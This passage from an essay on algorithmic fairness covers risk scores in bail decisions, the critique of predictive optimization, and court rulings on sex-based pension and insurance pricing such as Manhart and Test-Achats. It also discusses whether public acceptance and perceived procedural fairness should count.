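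Narayanan thinks it is a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair, because fairness belongs to the whole organisation that makes the decisions. After Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this disparity, which arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities. Within a single county, both races saw similar increases in release.

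*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Narayanan, applies a similar criticism to decisions that rest on machine-learning predictions of what individuals will do, which they call predictive optimization. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight important uses, including pretrial predictions of reoffending. They found that the same objections applied to all eight and that redesigning the software would not easily remove them. For example, the outcome in the data, such as arrest, often differs from the one that matters, and people have little chance to contest a prediction. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

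The statistics can still be useful despite these arguments. Narayanan considers unequal error rates a possible symptom of discrimination by the wider system, and objects only to treating equal rates as the goal. Many of the objections also apply to human decisions. An official who predicts reoffending by instinct is still jailing people for what they might do, so anyone who rejects COMPAS for this reason should also reject the official's prediction.

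### Men, women and life expectancy

Women live longer than men on average, so they draw a pension for longer. In the 1970s, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power therefore required its female employees to pay almost 15% more into their pension fund than men on the same salary. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted that the generalisation was true but still held that the higher payments were illegal sex discrimination, because federal employment law protects individuals and many women do not live as long as the average man.

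The pension fund would have passed both Eva's test and a calibration test by sex, because its forecasts matched the average for each sex. Hedden discusses a version of the coin example with nearly the same structure, in which the coins have no labels but everyone in room A is known to have a 10% coin and everyone in room B a 30% coin. The only way to give calibrated scores is to judge people by their room. If fairness cannot require both calibration and ignoring group membership, Hedden would be inclined to give up the second. For pension contributions, the Supreme Court instead required ignoring sex, though it regulated what employees paid and not what the fund's actuaries believed.

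The *Manhart* rule still stands. The Court extended it in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983) to plans that take equal contributions from men and women but pay women less each month, and relied on *Manhart* in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). The rule applies to employers but not to insurers that sell policies directly to the public.

A 2004 EU directive similarly barred those insurers from charging men and women different prices, but let countries make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a decisive factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exception. In 2011, the EU Court of Justice held, without needing to decide whether the statistics were right, that an exception with no time limit conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment. It struck the exception down from 21 December 2012.

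This rule still applies to new contracts. In 2026, Hinsch cited it as an example of a ban that can hurt the people it is meant to protect, since women cause fewer accidents than men but pay the same for car insurance. Insurers may still use sex in internal calculations, such as how much money to hold in reserve. The ruling does not cover workplace pensions, for which a separate directive still permits some differences based on life expectancy.

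Neither court banned all accurate generalisations. Insurers can charge young drivers more, for example, even though many drive carefully. The special treatment of sex has more to do with its history. In *Reed v. Reed* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men to women as administrators of dead people's estates. As Eidelson recounts, men in Idaho may well have had more business experience, but only because generations of women had been kept out of business. That explanation does not fit life expectancy, because nobody thinks women live longer as a result of discrimination. *Manhart* is therefore better evidence than *Reed* that the law can forbid charging someone more on the basis of a prediction that is accurate and has no unjust cause.

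### Does public acceptance settle anything?

Courts and the public can both be wrong about fairness. Many people accept a model because they believe it is more accurate than it is, and many misread error rates when they see them. Their acceptance is poor evidence that a decision is fair. It would be better evidence if they understood the figures and had heard the objections, but a majority could still approve of a rule that is unjust to a minority.

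A better argument for taking public opinion seriously is that somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for equality, and experts have no special authority over that choice. In Narayanan's example, Amazon chose areas for free same-day delivery in 2016 based on cost, and the service reached white residents at more than double the rate for black residents. Researchers can devise a fairness criterion to support almost any view of how far Amazon should correct for centuries of racial inequality. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should settle this question, and that the public will fiercely resist a criterion it finds unacceptable, however good the philosophy behind it. On this view, scholars who disagree with the public should try to persuade it.

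Perceived fairness may also affect whether people obey. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts, and about half of them again a year later. People who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to say that they obeyed the law, and this belief mattered more than their fear of being caught. It depended more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they got what they wanted.

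If the same holds for automated decisions, a court that replaced judges with a more accurate model could get less compliance, because defendants would see the procedure as less fair. Tyler's evidence is limited because he studied people's experience of human officials and relied on what they said about their own behaviour. People who already respect the law may also be quicker to call its procedures fair. Still, an institution that depends on cooperation has a practical reason to care how fair it seems.

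That reason applies whether or not an institution has earned people's acceptance. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, an empty sentence about regulations raised ratings. An office could add that sentence to every letter, and applicants would still not know why it had turned them down or how to show that it had made a mistake.
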